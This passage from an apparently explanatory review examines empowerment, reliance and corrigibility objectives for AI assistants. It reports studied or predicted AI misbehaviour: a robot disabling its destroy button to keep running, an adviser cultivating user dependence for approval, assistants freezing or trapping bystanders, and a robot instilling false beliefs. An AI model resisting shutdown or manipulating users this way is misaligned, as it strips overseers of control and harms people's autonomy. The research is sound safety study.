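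| System | What the training uses | Relation to capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, grid | Number of distinct final states | Close to it in a deterministic world |
| Du and colleagues, Lunar Lander | Variance of final positions | Stand-in, which can rank situations differently |
| Myers and colleagues | Mutual information under people's actual behaviour | Never above it, and often below |
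| Ellis and colleagues | Predictability of the next stretch of text | Stand-in, with no measurement of outcomes |

### Influence that the operator does not want

The hall with four rooms and a board of useless switches is a problem for any assistant that maximises capacity. Effective empowerment partly solves it. If a person walks towards one of the four rooms at random and never touches the board, working doors add 2 bits and working switches add nothing. But if the person idly flips switches, the board counts again. Effective empowerment, like goal revelation, also can't detect that somebody has swapped the doors.

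Myers and colleagues prove that effective empowerment guarantees people some success, which might seem to rule out such cases. For a sufficiently long horizon, they show that

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\, J,$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is effective empowerment added up over time, $J$ is the average reward that people achieve, and $\beta$ describes how consistently they choose better actions. The theorem assumes that people's possible rewards are spread evenly over all the states of the world. Somebody who cares about four rooms and not about the switches breaks that assumption.

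People may also want things that reduce their influence. A couple who have a child will have fewer choices of holiday, and Myers and colleagues say that an assistant should not hinder them for that reason. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* describes a simple version of this problem in an experiment by Franzmeyer and colleagues. The assistant acted to keep as many states as possible within another agent's reach. When it planned only a few steps ahead, it blocked the other agent from entering a narrow tunnel that led to a large reward, but it moved aside when it planned further ahead.

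A longer horizon helps if the narrow path leads to more options later, but not if someone has weighed the options and prefers fewer. The forum post replies that the values which conflict most with empowerment are also the ones most likely to change, so building them into an AI permanently could be disastrous. That is a reason to let people revise their aims, but it doesn't justify an assistant obstructing what they want now.

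Capacity can also include influence that a person couldn't use in practice. In the post's example, typing the right string of characters today would give you control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. A calculation over all possible actions would count that money as within your reach, much as the person in the box counted as having control of the AI without knowing the password. According to the post, practical estimates will probably consider only actions that people could plausibly find, and an AI seeking its own power would have to solve the same problem.

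### Help at a bystander's expense

An assistant that protects one person's influence may reduce someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested this on small grids with a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each walked to a goal, with a new goal appearing when they reached it, and boxes could block their way. Yang and colleagues trained the assistant to help only the user, then compared the bystander's effective empowerment over three steps with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random.

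They generated 100 layouts for each set of abilities. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost influence:

| What the assistant could do | Rewarded for the user's empowerment | Rewarded for helping with the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

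In some layouts, the assistant stayed on the bystander's goal. In others, the bystander started out trapped in a corner by a box, and the assistant left it there because freeing it would not help the user. The assistant that inferred goals often froze the bystander when the user was near. Yang and colleagues suggest that the empowerment-seeking assistant had less reason to freeze the bystander because it already modeled the bystander's movements as random.

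So the harm isn't unique to rewarding empowerment. The rates for the two rewards differed significantly only in the bottom two rows, where empowerment did better. The definition counts any loss, so the percentages show how often bystanders lost influence but not how much.

One remedy is to reward the assistant for both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on 110 layouts, in 106 of which the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. That share is far higher than in the main experiment, so these layouts can't have been typical of it. The combined reward increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 and had no significant effect in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. The combined reward also requires someone to decide how much weight to give each person's empowerment. Myers and colleagues add that a developer could reverse the sign of the reward and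 train a system to disempower chosen people.

### Open options and growing reliance

An assistant can gain influence over its operator without closing off any option. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an adviser that can only send messages. The user does as the message directs in a fraction $\varepsilon_t$ of rounds and otherwise acts as they would have anyway. Each message can change this fraction:

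$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta(m_t)\,(1-\varepsilon_t).$$

Here $\delta$ is how fast reliance fades and $\eta(m_t)$ is how strongly the message $m_t$ builds it. For example, if reliance never fades and every message closes 5% of the remaining gap to full reliance, a user who starts with no reliance follows about half of the advice after 14 messages and 90% after 45. Oberman compares this to a driver who gradually stops checking the directions on a phone and a year later can't reconstruct the route alone.

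He proves that if the adviser can recommend anything users could have done on their own, greater reliance never increases what users can guarantee for themselves and may reduce it. He then considers an adviser rewarded for the user's approval in each round. To build reliance, this adviser must give up some approval early in exchange for more later, which raises its total reward only if the relationship lasts long enough. In his worked example, the best strategy never builds reliance in sessions of 15 rounds but does in sessions of 16, so testing the adviser only in short sessions would not reveal the problem.

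Oberman's adviser isn't rewarded for the user's influence, and whether such a reward would help depends on how the designer calculates that influence. Suppose the user chooses between left and right, and the adviser always recommends left. If the designer assumes the user is free to ignore advice, the user's capacity is 1 bit, however strong the habit of following it has become. If the calculation includes the habit, a user who follows half of the advice turns right only half the times they intend to, which reduces the capacity to 0.32 bits. The reward therefore gives the adviser a reason to keep reliance low only if the calculation includes the habit.

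Resetting the adviser's memory often enough removes the incentive to build reliance, and an external limit on $\varepsilon_t$ bounds the loss in what users can guarantee. Neither restores what users have already lost through the adviser's steering. A single check at deployment gives no useful bound because reliance can grow afterwards. The model doesn't cover users who treat the advice as information and form a different plan of their own, or changes in what people want.

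*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, found that severe forms of potential disempowerment occurred in only a small percentage of them. But the researchers estimate that, with so many users, thousands of potentially disempowering interactions take place every day. They warn that training for short-term satisfaction may encourage behaviour that weakens people in the long term.

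### Correction as the agent's only aim

In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose narrowing the influence that the agent protects. The agent's only aim would be to keep its operator, whom they call the principal, able to understand, direct, correct and stop it. This influence resembles Turner's channel from the human to the AI's policy more than Klyubin's channel from actions to the world.

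Obedience follows from this aim because orders are one way an operator corrects an agent. In one of Potham and Harms's examples, an operator asks for drawings of cats. The agent reasons that cat pictures don't affect anyone's power to correct it. But ignoring even one order would weaken that power, so it draws the cats and mentions that this will use up art supplies. In another example, an agent finds a refrigerator open. Someone who wanted the food warm can still warm it later, but spoiled food can't be saved, so the agent closes the door and tells the operator.

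An agent trained only to keep its operator's influence high gives no weight to anyone else's interests. Potham and Harms describe an agent that refuses to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust and offers accurate history instead. They count this as a failure, because the agent is pursuing something other than its operator's power. Safety therefore depends heavily on who the operator is. Potham and Harms propose certification for operators, audits, legal liability and technical limits on some harmful actions regardless of orders. The technical limits would have to be separate from the agent's motivation, because otherwise staying open to correction would no longer be its only aim.

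Potham and Harms also conjecture that corrigibility reinforces itself, since an agent that wants to be correctable has a reason to become more so. An order to give up that aim would be a difficult test, because obeying it respects the operator's power at that moment but may end it afterwards. This is the conflict that tailcalled saw in an AI that tries to keep Turner's score high. Potham and Harms plan to train models of various sizes and test whether the models accept changes, but they report no experiments.

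### Rewarding attainable goals

Heitzig and Potham keep the broader aim of protecting people's power over the world. Their robot's objective is built on individual power, the score for how many goals a person could attain. The robot relies on its model of how people would pursue each possible goal, and never tries to find out which goal a person has.

For a group of people, the objective combines their individual scores $I_h$ at each moment:

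$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}.$$

The parameter $\xi$ sets how strongly the formula favours those with little power. With $\xi = 1$, here are three ways to divide 4 bits between two people:

| Individual power (bits) | Combined power (bits) |
|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 1.00 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.68 |
| 4 and 0 | −0.09 |

With $\xi = 2$, no increase for three other people who start at 1 bit can make up for reducing one person from 1 bit to 0. This would give the robot a strong reason not to treat a bystander as Yang's assistant did, provided its model includes the bystander.

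The objective then looks ahead over all possible futures:

$$L(s_t) = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\Big(\sum_{u\ge t}\gamma_r^{\,u-t}\,2^{-\eta P(s_u)}\Big)^{\rho}.$$

Later moments count for less, by a factor of $\gamma_r$ per step. The parameter $\eta$ gives extra weight to periods in which people have little power, and $\rho$ gives extra weight to unlucky futures. The robot is more likely to choose actions with higher expected scores, but it doesn't always choose the highest-scoring one. Heitzig and Potham call this soft maximisation. They prefer it because the formula probably misses some aspects of power, and a robot that always maximised the score would exploit those gaps.

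They predict the resulting behaviour from small mathematical models. In one, a person makes a mistake 10% of the time, and the robot decides how many times in a row it must hear the same order before acting. If the orders don't match, the person starts again. With a discount of 1% per step, the person's chance of getting what they want is:

| Identical orders required | Discounted chance of success |
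|---|---|
| 1 | 0.891 |
| 2 | 0.964 |
| 3 | 0.958 |
| 4 | 0.941 |

The robot therefore asks for confirmation once, whereas an assistant maximising capacity would not ask, because capacity does not account for human error. Heitzig and Potham also predict that their robot would make binding commitments about how it will respond to orders, since people can plan better when they know what it will do.

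The robot's predicted response to being switched off is less reassuring. In another of their models, it can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button. It usually leaves the pause button working, because a pause interrupts its help only temporarily. For most parameter values, it disables the destroy button, because destruction would end its help permanently. It may also disable the pause button if people would press it often or depend heavily on the robot. A more useful robot has a stronger reason to keep running. Potham and Harms's agent, by contrast, is supposed to accept any shutdown, although Potham helped design both agents.

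Heitzig and Potham list other possible side effects. The robot might give people false beliefs about one another's behaviour if this helped them to cooperate. It might also gain more power than it gives to humans, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand. They argue that such effects may not be undesirable, since they occur only when they raise combined human power. But the robot calculates that power from its own model, and an operator may want to destroy the robot because the model is wrong. To reduce people's dependence on the robot, Heitzig and Potham suggest making it plan as though it might at any time start acting at random or against human power.

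The evidence so far is mostly mathematical. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), an earlier paper on the approach, also draws on a learning experiment in a grid world. Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to find faults in the whole system, including its model of the world and its list of possible goals. They worry that training could produce convenient but inaccurate versions of both, which would make the robot overestimate how much people can achieve. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, do not claim that empowerment, goal revelation or individual power is a safe objective on its own. They say that a system rewarded for attainable goals can manipulate which goals count.
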